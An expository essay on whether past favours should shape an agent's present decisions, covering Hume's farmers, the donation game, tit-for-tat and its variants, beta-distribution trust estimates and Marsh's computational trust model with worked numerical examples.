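# Reciprocity and obligation in cooperation between agents: should past favours change present decisions?

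## What it means for a past favour to count

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you, helping those who helped and refusing those who refused. Biologists and economists study it because it may explain why self-interested agents help one another at all. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices affecting others, including companies and computer programs as well as people. Moral philosophers ask whether reciprocity is also a duty. Both inquiries bear on the everyday decision an agent faces when someone who has helped it before makes a request, and it must decide whether that help should affect its answer.

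### One favour and one request

Agent B once spent an hour checking a long calculation for agent A, and found a mistake that would have wasted three hours of A's work. They didn't agree on anything in return, and A has done nothing for B since. Now B has a calculation of its own and asks A to spend an hour checking it.

B's hour was a favour: an act that requires the giver to give something up, benefits the receiver, and comes without an agreed return. If A had said beforehand "check mine and I will check yours", A would now have a promise to keep, and the case would be much less puzzling. The philosopher David Hume made much the same distinction in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He thought that people invented promises to distinguish dealings for advantage from the services that friends do one another. On his account, whoever makes a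 promise accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it, but A made no promise and so has not accepted this.

A reciprocates if it gives B an hour of help in return for an earlier favour. A also reciprocates if it refuses to help B because B refused to help A.

B's favour counted in A's decision only if A would have answered differently had B never done it, with everything else about B and the request the same. A's helping B doesn't prove that the favour counted, because A might like B or check calculations for anybody who asks.

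### A single encounter

Game theorists reduce this kind of decision to the donation game, in which an agent can give up an amount c to provide another agent with a larger benefit b. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) surveys the games researchers use to study reputation and sets out the standard form of this one, in which only the donor has a choice. If the donor helps, the donor's payoff is −c and the recipient's is b; otherwise both get nothing. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with b = 3 and c = 1. The same numbers fit A and B if the unit is an hour of work and B would save as many hours as A did.

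Suppose that A has received no favour and the request comes from a stranger. The two will meet once, neither could recognise the other afterwards, and nobody is watching. Helping leaves A with −1 and refusing leaves A with 0, so an A that cares only about its own payoff refuses, even though this prevents a net gain of 2 for the pair. A would still refuse if the benefit to the stranger were 300 instead of 3. Biologists face the same difficulty, with payoffs measured in offspring instead of hours. Nowak (2026) writes in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that natural selection opposes cooperation unless some mechanism favours it. He uses "mechanism" to mean a way of structuring the interactions in a population that improves the cooperators' chances.

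If we include the past favour, A starts with 3 and B with −1 from the hour B gave. If A returns the favour, A ends with 3 − 1 = 2 and B with −1 + 3 = 2. If A refuses, A stays at 3 and B at −1. Refusing still leaves A better off by 1, as it did with the stranger, because A has the 3 from B's favour either way. A past gain cannot by itself give a self-interested agent a reason to do anything. For the favour to count, something else has to connect it to the present choice.

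Two donation games, one in each direction, give four possible histories:

| | B helps A | B does not help A |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps B** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not help B** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by refusing whether B helps (3 rather than 2) or refuses (0 rather than −1), and the same holds for B. Yet both do better when both help than when neither does. The donation game can be split into two separate favours, which is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. As Hübner and colleagues point out, the effect of one agent's help in this game does not depend on whether the other helps too. A's hour lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3 whether or not B helps, so one can examine A's decision without first settling what B ought to have done.

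### Hume's two farmers

Hume described the problem two centuries before anyone drew such a table. In his version, as in the case of A and B, the two favours fall on different days. Two neighbours grow corn, and both would profit if each helped with the other's harvest. "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow," one of them reasons. But he has no kindness for his neighbour and knows that his neighbour has none for him. If he helped today in the hope of a return, he would be depending on gratitude, and he expects to be disappointed. So he doesn't help, his neighbour doesn't help him the next day, and both lose their harvests.

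Taking turns does not get the farmers to cooperate, even though the second farmer can see what the first has done before he decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), which credits the philosophers Skyrms and Vanderschraaf with the name "farmer's dilemma", shows why by working backwards from the last decision. With the payoffs from the table, if the second farmer has received help, he finishes with 2 if he returns it and 3 if he keeps his day, so he keeps his day. If he has received no help, he finishes with −1 if he helps anyway and 0 if he refuses, so he refuses. The first farmer can work this out in advance. Helping would leave him with −1 and not helping would leave him with 0, so he does not help, and they both end with 0 when they could each have had 2.

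A is in the second farmer's position on the second day, except that B has already done the labour that Hume's speaker withheld. By the farmers' reasoning, B should not have helped. Perhaps B was not purely self-interested, or misjudged A, or was counting on something that the bare game leaves out. Whatever the reason, B has already taken the risk of helping first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people tend to regard the first mover's help as generous, or perhaps calculating, and the second mover's as fair. Only the first mover can be called trusting, since A does not have to trust B to repay an hour that B has already given.

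Hume called gratitude "a slender security", but he thought neighbours could still come to help each other with their harvests. He described two reasons why a person might return a service. The first is to keep a useful exchange going. I help you, though I feel no kindness for you, because I foresee that you will return the service in the expectation of more, and to keep up the same exchange "with me or with others". The second is friendship, in which people return a service "without any view but that of recompensing my past services". An onlooker would see the same day's work in the field in both cases, but the first farmer is working to secure help with next year's harvest, while the friend is repaying help with last year's.

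### Four ways for the favour to matter

Hume's two reasons correspond to what economists now call instrumental reciprocity, which is repaying for the sake of future gain, and intrinsic reciprocity, which is repaying when no such gain is possible. This division is slightly too coarse for A's decision, because B's hour could also have taught A something, and because "recompensing" can mean either settling an account or meeting a duty.

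B's favour is evidence about how B will behave, because B gave up an hour when nothing compelled it to. That evidence helps A only where A's own result depends on what B does later. In the bare donation game it does not, since B does nothing after A has chosen. But if the checking takes both of them, A's hour is wasted when B loses interest halfway. It then matters a good deal whether B tends to finish what it starts, and the old favour is evidence about that. A could learn much the same from a favour that B did for a third agent, C, or from a reliable report by someone who has worked with B. The favour would be just as informative if A had repaid it long ago.

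The second possibility is incentive. A helps because helping will encourage B, or others who hear of it, to help A in future. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls a return of kindness instrumental reciprocity when it serves to sustain a profitable long-term relationship or to earn a profitable reputation as a reliable associate. A gives up 1 now for the prospect of 3 later. The past favour matters here only because of how others will respond to A's answer. If B would go on helping whether or not A repaid, a purely instrumental A would have no reason to repay.

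B's hour may also have left A with a debt. A keeps a balance of favours, meaning what it has received from B minus what it has given back, and follows a rule for acting on it, such as helping any agent it owes. The balance depends on the unit. A owes 3 if the hour is measured by its benefit to A, 1 if it is measured by its cost to B, and one favour if favours are simply counted. As long as every favour has the same cost and benefit, returning one hour clears the debt on all three measures. When favours differ in size, who owes whom can depend on the measure. An agent can keep such an account without any view about what is right.

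An obligation, as used here, is a reason to repay that holds even when the receiver of the favour gains nothing further by repaying. If A repays for this reason, A thinks that it owes B the hour and that refusing would wrong B. Moral theories of gratitude differ on when such a reason exists and how strong it is.

Debt and obligation are easy to confuse because people use "owe" for both, but Hume made a remark that separates them. He wrote that when a benefactor gives with an eye to his own interest, this "takes off from the obligation". Suppose it came out that B had checked the calculation only to have a claim on A later. If Hume is right, A's obligation shrinks and may vanish. The debt stays the same, because B still spent the hour and A still saved three.

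### Whose conduct toward whom

Two more terms describe what A considers when it decides, rather than why it cares. Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you, and indirect reciprocity means treating an agent according to how it has treated others. Nowak summarises direct reciprocity as depending on repetition and indirect reciprocity as depending on reputation. Direct reciprocity works only if the same two agents keep meeting, whereas Hübner and colleagues explain that indirect reciprocity only requires agents to keep interacting within a larger community.

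Direct reciprocity can give the opposite answer to a rule that also counts how the other agent treated third parties. Suppose B helped A in the spring, turned down a similar request from C in the summer, and now asks A for help. Under tit-for-tat, the simplest form of direct reciprocity, A copies whatever B last did to A, and so helps. If A instead copies B's most recent act toward anybody, A refuses.

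Evidence and incentive apply to both direct and indirect reciprocity, since A can learn from what B did to C and can care what C hears about A. Debt applies only to direct reciprocity, because A owes B nothing for B's favour to C.

### The view that the favour should not count

A fifth position is that B's old favour should have no influence on A's answer. On this view, A considers how much of a burden the hour would be, how much B needs it, and what else A could do with the time. A may well still help B, and would help a stranger with the same need on the same terms.

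The view is strongest when the hour A would spend belongs to someone else. Agents often decide on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose interests they are supposed to serve. If A is a program that checks designs for an engineering firm, and B is a program that works for a different firm, every hour A spends on B's calculation is an hour of the first firm's computing time, and that firm may have no interest in the past favour. The same worry applies to a purchasing manager whom a supplier once helped with a personal problem. Under the strict form of the view, A must ignore the favour when deciding. A milder form would let A treat the favour as evidence of B's reliability, which may matter to the principal too, but would forbid A to repay it with the principal's resources.

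### The last encounter

In ordinary life these reasons support the same action. When A returns B's favour, A may be acting on what it learned about B, keeping B well disposed, balancing favours given and received, and doing its duty all at once, and no onlooker could tell which of these reasons moved it. Separating them requires constructing a case in which some of them cannot operate.

Suppose, then, that B is about to leave for good, so A and B will not meet again after this decision, and that nobody else will learn what A did. Call this a last encounter. Suppose also that A has worked beside B for years and knows B's character as well as anyone could. A can learn nothing more about B from the old favour, and A's choice will not affect B's future help or A's reputation. If the favour still makes A more willing to give the hour, neither evidence nor incentive can explain it, so the cause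 must be a debt or an obligation.

Both conditions are necessary. If A does not yet know B well, A might help at a last encounter because the favour suggests that B will do its share of the checking that afternoon. If word could reach C, A might help for the sake of its reputation. A could also help out of simple kindness, so we need to compare B with another agent, D, who asks for the same hour, is also leaving for good, and has a character A knows equally well, but who never did A a favour. If A helps both, it is being generous and the favour has not counted, but if it helps B and turns D away, it is repaying the favour.

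Actual last encounters are hard to find. Sobel concedes that essentially all exchanges in natural settings can be viewed as part of some long-term interaction, so a determined sceptic can nearly always attribute a returned favour to incentive. He still argues for models that allow for intrinsic reciprocity, because they can explain some economic behaviour more clearly and intuitively. But since the sceptic's explanation is nearly always available, watching people repay one another in daily life will rarely settle why they do it.

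## Favours as evidence, and favours as debts, in one trust model

A programmer who builds A has to decide why A repays B, though an onlooker can leave the reason open. The program has to store something about B's hour of help, and what it stores limits how the favour can affect later decisions. If A stores only an estimate of how likely B is to help, the favour can count only as evidence. If A also records what it owes, the favour can count as a debt too.

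### One favour as evidence

Suppose A keeps two counts for B: s, the number of times B has helped, and f, the number of times B has refused. A can then estimate the chance that B will help on the next occasion as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The formula assumes that B helps with some fixed probability that A doesn't know. At the start, A regards every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each act of help shifts A's belief towards higher values, and each refusal shifts it towards lower ones. The resulting belief is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean. The estimate is 1/2 with no history and 2/3 after one favour.

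Jøsang and Ismail built a reputation system on this estimate, and *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts it for AI agents that negotiate with one another and run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. The language model only counts public events, each distinct event once, and ordinary code turns the counts into a trust score.

The table compares this estimate with a simple count of debts, for an A that has never returned anything.

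| B's record towards A | A's estimate that B will help | Favours A owes B |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.500 | 0 |
| Helped once | 0.667 | 1 |
| Helped once, refused twice | 0.400 | 1 |
| Helped 10 times | 0.917 | 10 |
| Helped 11 times | 0.923 | 11 |
| Helped 19 times, refused 9 times | 0.667 | 19 |

B's first favour raises A's estimate of B by 0.167, and its eleventh raises it by only 0.006 because A already has ten favours as evidence. The two favours count equally as debts, since each took B an hour. A rates a partner that helped once and refused twice below a stranger, but still owes that partner one favour.

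The agent that helped 19 times out of 28 gets the same estimate as the agent that helped the one time it was asked, although A has far more evidence about the first. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), which also rates AI agents with a pair of counts, accounts for this difference. The ratio of the counts gives the estimate, and their total indicates how certain it is.

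Suppose B proposes a joint job that would take A one hour and save it 1.7 hours, but only if B does its share. With no history, A estimates the probability of that at 0.5, so it expects a net gain of 1.7 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.15 hours and declines. After one favour from B, it expects 1.7 × 0.667 − 1 = 0.13 hours and accepts. The eleventh favour raises A's expected gain only from 0.56 to 0.57 hours, which would rarely change its decision.

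### The case for leaving the debt out

One argument for A stopping at the estimate is that the estimate already includes the favour. If A judged that B would probably do its share, partly because B had helped before, and then added a bonus for that help, A would count the same hour of B's work twice. Under the formula's assumptions, s and f contain all the information the history gives about B's next move. A bonus therefore cannot improve the prediction, so an A that cares only about how the job turns out has no reason to add one.

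The estimate also needs less bookkeeping. A must record B's conduct, but it doesn't have to record what it gave back, choose a unit for measuring favours, or argue with B about whether a small return cleared a large debt. It can add C's experiences with B to its own. It can also give old evidence less weight, since B's habits may have changed, whereas it would be odd for an unpaid debt to shrink merely because A had put off paying it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* discounts older evidence, which keeps trust between 1/12 and 11/12.

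Many current language models can form a judgement of this kind from a plain history of past interactions. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested how often models could identify the most reliable of four peers. On one set of exam questions, most models did so more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, the leading models scored above 85%, while two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test only covered reliability in answering exam questions, so it doesn't show that the models would be equally good at judging willingness to do favours.

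Suppose B does ten small services that A neither wanted nor asked for, then requests a whole day's work. If A decides by what it owes, B has chosen both how much A owes and when A must repay it. If A treats the services as evidence, it learns that B does small services, from which it can infer little about a day-long job.

B could still get around this protection by building a good record with small favours and then letting A down when the stakes were high. The agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* ignore inferred motives when counting, so a similar counter would give a calculated gift as much credit as a kind one. A could defend itself by counting only help in comparable jobs. The evidence-only rule does guarantee that B's gifts can't change A's decision when A's own result doesn't depend on B.

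The double-counting argument is weaker than it looks. When a borrower pays an instalment on a loan, her credit record improves and her balance shrinks. The bank is right to record the payment in both places, because one record tracks her reliability and the other tracks what she owes. Someone who believes in debts of favour will say that B's hour can likewise be both evidence about B and a debt A owes. To exclude the debt, the evidence-only view needs a further premise, that A's answer should depend only on its consequences. Critics of that premise can point out that the favour would then have no bearing on A's answer in their last encounter.

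The view is also of little use for the unchecked calculation, where A's result doesn't depend on what B does next. A would reach the same answer whether its estimate was 0.4 or 0.9.

### Marsh's two numbers

One early model of trust for computer programs treats favours both as evidence and as debts, so we can see how each treatment affects a decision. Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), proposed a way for artificial agents to decide when to cooperate with one another. Each agent compares how much it trusts the other with how much trust it needs to cooperate.

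Marsh distinguishes general trust, which A has in B overall, from situational trust, which A has in B for a particular job. He would trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Both run from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He excludes +1 because he regards blind trust as no trust at all, since the truster has stopped considering the other agent. The formula for situational trust is

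situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what A stands to gain from the job, on a scale from −1 to 1. Importance, from 0 to 1, is how much the job matters to A at the moment. For the last term, a "realist" agent averages its trust in B over the similar situations it can remember. An optimist takes the highest remembered value and a pessimist the lowest. B's past help affects this term, because good experiences raise trust and bad ones lower it.

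The amount of trust that A needs is the cooperation threshold:

cooperation threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

A cooperates if situational trust exceeds the threshold, which is higher for a risky job and lower for a competent partner. The threshold is also higher for an important job, on the reasoning that such a job needs to be done well. Marsh offers another version for urgent jobs, in which importance lowers the threshold because the work has to get done somehow.

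Importance multiplies both numbers, so it cancels out of the comparison. As long as importance and the sum in the brackets are positive, and A has judged B's competence separately, A cooperates whenever

utility × trust × (competence + trust) > risk

Trust appears twice on the left, so a favour that raises A's trust in B helps B in two ways, even before reciprocation is considered: it increases the trust A has and decreases the trust A needs.

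Marsh knew that including trust in the threshold caused problems. If A's distrust of B equals its estimate of B's competence, calculating the threshold means dividing by zero. If the distrust is greater, the threshold becomes negative, and Marsh describes some of the resulting behaviour as "clearly nonsensical". He kept trust in the threshold for the rest of the thesis but thought he might remove it later.

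Marsh introduces these formulas with the assumption that A is not "in debt" to B, expressly to rule out A helping in return for something B has done. He later notes that his examples assume "the only considerations agents make involve trust". So the basic model is close to the evidence-only view. Marsh doesn't deny that favours create debts, but he sets debts aside to study trust alone.

### Adding reciprocation

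Marsh brings the debts back in a separate extension. His example is a student who helped a friend with homework last week and might reasonably expect the friend to help her move a table today. He considers only the most recent dealings between the two agents and sorts them into four states. In his table, one agent decides whether to help and the other then adjusts its trust. With A deciding and B adjusting, and both remembering what happened, the table comes to this:

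| Latest history | Does A lean towards helping? | B's trust in A if A helps | B's trust in A if A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| B helped, A has not repaid | Yes | About the same | Falls a lot |
| A helped, B has not repaid | No, unless the relationship continues | Rises | Same, or falls a little |
| B helped, A repaid | More so if the relationship continues | About the same | Falls a lot |
| A helped, B repaid | More so if the relationship continues | About the same | Falls a lot |

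The top row is the case of the unchecked calculation. B expects help, so getting it barely changes B's opinion of A, whereas a refusal seriously damages it. In the second row, B asks for more help while it still owes A. Marsh thinks A then has little reason to help, unless the two are used to helping each other and A expects to benefit in turn.

Artificial agents have finite memories, so Marsh considers what happens when A or B forgets. If B has forgotten the history, its trust rises a little when A helps and falls a little when A refuses, in all four states. If A has forgotten, the history does not incline it to help or refuse, although B may still expect repayment.

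Forgetting can also leave the two agents in different states. Suppose A helped B and B repaid, but B remembers only its own act of help. B will think that it is in the top row and that A owes it a favour, while A believes they are even. Forgetting can happen with the evidence-only estimate too, but there it only makes A's prediction worse, without giving B a claim that A would reject.

B's reactions are the same in three of the four rows. If A refuses, B's trust falls by the larger amount whether A still owes a favour or has already repaid one. If the table worked like an account of debts, repaying would spare A the larger fall. Marsh's explanation is that a sudden refusal does a lot of damage when two agents are in the habit of helping each other.

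The table affects A's decision through the threshold. If A leans towards helping, A multiplies the threshold by a "reduction percentage", which A works out from the history of the relationship. Marsh first suggests a reduction of "say, 10%". Multiplying by 10% would leave only a tenth of the threshold, so A presumably has to multiply by 90%. The reduction doesn't force A to help, because the risk may still be too great or B too incompetent.

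Marsh also gives rules for how trust changes. If B helped A earlier and A now refuses to help B, B's trust in A falls sharply. If A repays the favour, B's trust stays the same or rises slightly, because repayment only confirms that B was right to help.

Evidence can explain most of these rules, even though they look like rules about debts. In the two-count estimate, an agent with ten acts of help and no refusals scores 0.917. One more act of help raises the score by 0.006, while one refusal lowers it by 0.071, eleven times as much. Help from an agent with a good record is expected, so it adds little information. In Marsh's rule, the large drop also depends on B having helped A before. Evidence could explain this too. If most agents repay those who helped them, refusing a benefactor reveals more about A than refusing a stranger would. The two-count estimate misses this because it treats all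 refusals alike, but counting the two kinds of refusal separately could capture it.

The reduction in the threshold is harder to explain this way. A's estimate of trust already includes everything it learned from B's favour, so A has no new evidence about B when it lowers the amount of trust it requires.

### Moving the furniture

Marsh applies the formulas to agents that move furniture. A and B are in a room, and each has to take a piece to the door that is too heavy for one agent to move. A is deciding whether to work with B, whom it knows well. A puts the utility of moving its piece at 0.8 and the importance at 0.5, and its average trust in B is 0.63, so its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. B is a friend and will be careful, so A sets the risk at 0.4. It puts B's competence at 0.7. The threshold is 0.4 ÷ (0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.1504. A's situational trust is above this, so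 A is willing to cooperate.

Marsh then adds reciprocation. Because A and B are in a continuing relationship in which they return each other's help, he cuts the threshold by 50%, to 0.0752. A was already willing, and a lower threshold can only turn a refusal into an acceptance, so this example cannot show whether the reduction matters. Marsh does not say that A owes B anything at this point, so the reduction reflects a habit of mutual help rather than an unreturned favour.

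In Marsh's second example, A trusts B much less (0.25 on average), and both agents are under strict orders to move the furniture. Utility is still 0.8 and importance is 0.85, which gives a situational trust of 0.17. With risk at 0.3 and competence at 0.8, the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.8 + 0.25) × 0.85 = 0.243. A's trust is below the threshold, so A refuses. Marsh applies no discount because neither agent is in debt to the other and they have no continuing relationship. He suggests that A protect itself with a "safety net", such as moving each piece a little at a time in turn, or watching B throughout.

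The next calculation is not Marsh's. Suppose the second example is unchanged except that B once did A a favour, which A has not repaid. A 50% reduction lowers the threshold to 0.121, below A's trust of 0.17, so A cooperates. A 10% reduction, the figure Marsh first suggested, lowers it only to 0.219, so A still refuses. A cooperates only if the reduction exceeds 30%. Marsh's two percentages are equally well supported, but they lead A to opposite decisions.

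The result also depends on the other numbers. Marsh describes B's competence and the risk as unchanged from the first example, but in his figures competence rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and risk falls from 0.4 to 0.3. With the earlier figures, the threshold would be 0.358, or 0.179 after the 50% discount. A would then refuse even with the discount, falling short of the threshold by less than 0.01.

Reciprocation makes a visible difference in Marsh's own working only in a third example. A can now choose between B and a professional furniture remover whom it has never met. A trusts B more for this job, 0.268 against 0.20. But the professional is so competent that A's threshold for working with him is 0.0839, slightly below the 0.085 for B. The 50% cut lowers B's threshold to 0.0425. Marsh considers four ways of choosing a partner: by general trust, by situational trust, by the lowest threshold, and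 by the widest gap between trust and threshold. B wins on all four. Without the cut, the professional would win narrowly on the lowest threshold, and B would still win on the other three.

### What the percentage measures

Marsh doesn't derive the 10% or the 50% from anything else in the model. He leaves each agent to work out the figure from the relationship's history, "as partly described" in the table, but the table has no column for the size or number of favours, so a minute's help and a week's help put A in the same state. Agents that decide by a running balance of favours, like those the computer scientist Sandip Sen designed, can at least tell the two apart.

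One of Marsh's simulations shows how unreturned favours can accumulate. Two agents, A and B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both were what he called "simple" trusters, agents that use no rules of reciprocation. An agent that defected against a cooperator scored 5 while the cooperator scored 0, and if both defected each scored 1. So when B cooperated with a defecting A, it gave up 1 point and gave A 4 more, which makes it a favour. B began with a great deal of trust in A, while A had very little in B. After 112 rounds A had 555 points and B had none, so at 5 points each, A had received 111 favours and returned none.

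During those rounds, A's situational trust in B rose from 0.39 to 0.44, and its threshold fell from 1.297 to 1.01. (The simulation evidently did not keep these numbers within the model's usual range.) Marsh observed that A seemed likely to cooperate eventually, but at considerable loss to B. Applying his 50% reduction at the end of the run would have lowered the threshold to 0.505, which is still above 0.44. A would have kept refusing after 111 unreturned favours because the reduction does not grow with the number of favours.

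A percentage reduction also makes a favour count for more when the next job is riskier. Doubling the risk doubles the threshold, and so doubles the amount that a 50% reduction takes off. B's hour would therefore lower A's threshold most on the riskiest jobs, where A most needs to be cautious. If the reduction represented a debt of one hour, we would expect it to take off the same amount however risky the next job was.

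In this model, double-counting a favour can reverse a decision that neither of its effects would change alone. In the second furniture example, if B's favour raises A's average trust from 0.25 to 0.31 but there is no discount, A's situational trust is 0.211 and its threshold is 0.230, so A refuses. With a 10% discount but no rise in trust, A also refuses, as before. If the favour does both, the threshold falls to 0.207, which is below A's situational trust of 0.211, so A cooperates.

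As with the bank, this is a mistake only if both effects are meant to measure the same thing, which is unclear in Marsh's model. If the reduction reflects A's growing confidence in a partner that has proved itself, A has already counted that confidence twice, because trust appears in both formulas. If it reflects a debt, it should disappear once A has repaid, but Marsh still applies it when friends are even. Perhaps the reduction is best read as the value of the relationship to A. That would justify applying it to friends who are even, but B's old favour would then matter only as a sign of help to come.

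Including a debt in the threshold is also awkward when B simply wants a favour. The threshold rises as B's competence falls, which makes sense if A is about to carry a wardrobe with B. But if B wants A to check a calculation, B's lack of skill is a reason it needs help, and Marsh's formula would make A less willing to give it.

Marsh seems to have felt this difficulty when he considered his example from the third agent's point of view. That agent has no furniture to move and gains nothing from the job. Marsh drops the threshold and considers three reasons such an agent might help: altruism, returning a past favour to one of the others, or payment. He sets the price at $10 for every 0.1 of utility that the helper loses. He gives no formula for returning a favour, which is the closest he comes to A's decision about the calculation.

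### The later version

Almost three decades later, Marsh set out the model again in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of his textbook *Trust Systems* (2021). The formula for situational trust is unchanged. The threshold is now perceived risk divided by perceived competence, times importance, without the reduction percentage or the trust term that Marsh had doubts about in the thesis. Elsewhere in the book, Marsh discusses animals and people who help in the expectation of a return, but he does not formalise this reciprocity.

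*And so, to Calculations* keeps the unequal changes in trust but makes them more general. It suggests that trust should rise slowly after any good experience and fall quickly after any bad one, whether or not anyone was repaying a favour. This brings the later model closer to the evidence-only view, because B's conduct can now affect A's trust without A having to remember who helped first.

The chapter doesn't return to the furniture, but the old numbers can be used in the new formula. In the first example, A's situational trust is still 0.252. Without trust in the denominator, the threshold becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.286, so A refuses to work with a friend it has exchanged help with many times. Lowering the threshold by 12% would be enough for A to agree. The later model no longer includes the 50% discount, which made no difference in 1994 but would change A's decision here.

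The later model has a term that could have the same effect. A may lower the threshold by the regret it expects to feel if it doesn't go ahead, and here an expected regret of 0.034 would be enough. Marsh lets whoever builds the agent decide what goes into that number. A programmer could include the future help that A would lose by turning B away, or the discomfort of leaving a favour unreturned. Only the discomfort would still count if B had no more help to give.

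## Repaying as a way to keep others cooperating

If A knows that B helps agents that help it and refuses agents that refuse it, A can expect its answer today to affect whether B helps next time. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour help that disadvantages the helper at the time, even between unrelated animals, provided that they meet often enough for the help to be returned. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton analysed the idea as a repeated game in 1981. Their work supports a strategic reason for A to consider B's past conduct, because others have a reason to help A if they know that it repays help and refuses those who refuse it.

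### How often the two must meet

Suppose A and B play the donation game repeatedly, and in every encounter each decides whether to help the other. After each encounter they meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. B plays tit-for-tat, so it helps in the first encounter and then copies A's previous move.

If A always helps, it gains b − c per encounter. The expected number of encounters is 1/(1 − w), so A expects (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. If A always refuses, it gains b once and nothing afterwards, because B stops helping. Always helping is at least as good when

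(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, w must be at least one third. At exactly one third, A and B expect to meet 1.5 times, and A gets 3 whether it always helps or always refuses. At w = 0.9, they expect to meet ten times, and A gets 20 by always helping but still 3 by always refusing.

We can reach the same threshold by considering one act of help. A loses c by helping now and gains b from B's help in return if they meet again, so helping is worthwhile when w × b ≥ c. Since this holds for every act, A can't do better than constant help by occasionally refusing either. The calculation also works for partners less strict than tit-for-tat. If A's help raises the chance that B helps next time by x, helping is worthwhile when w × b × x ≥ c. If B always helps or never helps, x is zero.

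An agent that uses tit-for-tat helps a partner who helped it last time, but it would also help a partner it had never met. So a past favour changes its decision only compared with a past refusal, which would have led the agent to refuse in turn.

If w ≥ c/b, two agents who have started helping each other have reason to continue, but the condition doesn't guarantee that they will start. If A and B both always refuse, neither can gain by helping, because the other would take the help and still refuse.

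### A known last encounter

The argument fails if both agents know which encounter will be their last. Suppose they will meet exactly ten times. Self-interested agents can reason backwards from the tenth encounter, as Hume's farmers could from the second harvest. Neither will help in the tenth, so neither has a reason to help in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies if they know only an upper limit on the number of encounters. If each encounter instead has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another (w = 0.9), they also expect ten encounters on average, but cooperation can last because they are always likely to meet again.

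In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of AI agents that gossip about one another, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for a population whose members keep changing partners. If everyone knows when the game ends, constant refusal is the only outcome in which no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point, even when every agent can see all of the others' past actions.

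The backward reasoning works only if each agent is sure that the other will refuse at the end. If A thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B would return a favour even in the tenth encounter, then helping in the ninth is worthwhile.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat agents

Suppose that A and B both use tit-for-tat and have been helping each other for a long time. Then A refuses by mistake. B helped in that encounter, so A gets 3 and B gets −1. In the next encounter, B copies A's refusal while A copies B's help. From then on they take turns refusing, and each averages 1 per encounter instead of 2. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describe this as a long vendetta.

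Only another mistake can end the feud. If the agent due to refuse helps by mistake, both return to helping. If the agent due to help refuses by mistake, both keep refusing until one of them makes another mistake. When the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual help, a quarter in mutual refusal and half in feuds. Each agent therefore scores an average of 1 in the long run, however rare mistakes are. Rarer mistakes lengthen the feuds as well as the periods of mutual help.

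B also harms itself by retaliating. At w = 0.9, B can expect 20 from then on if it overlooks A's mistake, but only about 11 if it starts the feud. Whenever w is above c/b and A plays tit-for-tat, B does better to forgive the mistake than to carry out the threat of refusal that gave A a reason to help.

### Generosity, win-stay lose-shift and contrition

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) list three approaches to such errors: making a reciprocating strategy more generous, making it contrite, or replacing it with a strategy called Pavlov.

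A generous tit-for-tat agent always returns help but answers a refusal with help some of the time. If it does so with probability q, one mistake leads on average to 1/q encounters in which only one agent helps, including the encounter with the mistake. That makes three such encounters if q is one third. A higher q ends the feud sooner but also makes refusing more attractive. A's help now raises B's chance of helping next time only from q to 1, so A has reason to help only if w × b × (1 − q) ≥ c. This sets a limit on generosity:

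q ≤ 1 − c/(w × b)

With b = 3 and c = 1, B can overlook up to 63% of refusals when w = 0.9, but only a third of them when w = 0.5. At w = 1/3, B can't overlook any.

Under Pavlov, also known as win-stay lose-shift, an agent repeats its last choice if it got a payoff of 3 or 2, and switches if it got 0 or −1. It doesn't consider who has done what for whom. When A refuses by mistake, A gets 3 and so refuses again, while B gets −1 and switches to refusing. Both now get 0, so both switch to helping. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, reported the rule's unexpected success in simulations with mutation and selection. But it needs a longer relationship to deter refusals. A deliberate refusal brings A 3 and then 0, compared with 2 and 2 for helping, so A is deterred only if w is at least one half. And if A accidentally refuses a partner that always helps, A gets 3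 and keeps refusing.

A contrite agent doesn't retaliate when its own mistake provoked the other agent's refusal. If agent A refuses to help agent B by mistake, B refuses in the next encounter, but A helps. They then go back to helping each other.

The table shows the effects of A's mistake over four encounters. Without the mistake, each agent would have 8. The last row shows how many hours an agent would give to a partner that always refuses.

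| | Tit-for-tat | Generous (q = 1/3), if B overlooks the mistake | Win-stay lose-shift | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter 1 | Only B helps | Only B helps | Only B helps | Only B helps |
| Encounter 2 | Only A helps | Both help | Neither helps | Only A helps |
| Encounter 3 | Only B helps | Both help | Both help | Both help |
| Encounter 4 | Only A helps | Both help | Both help | Both help |
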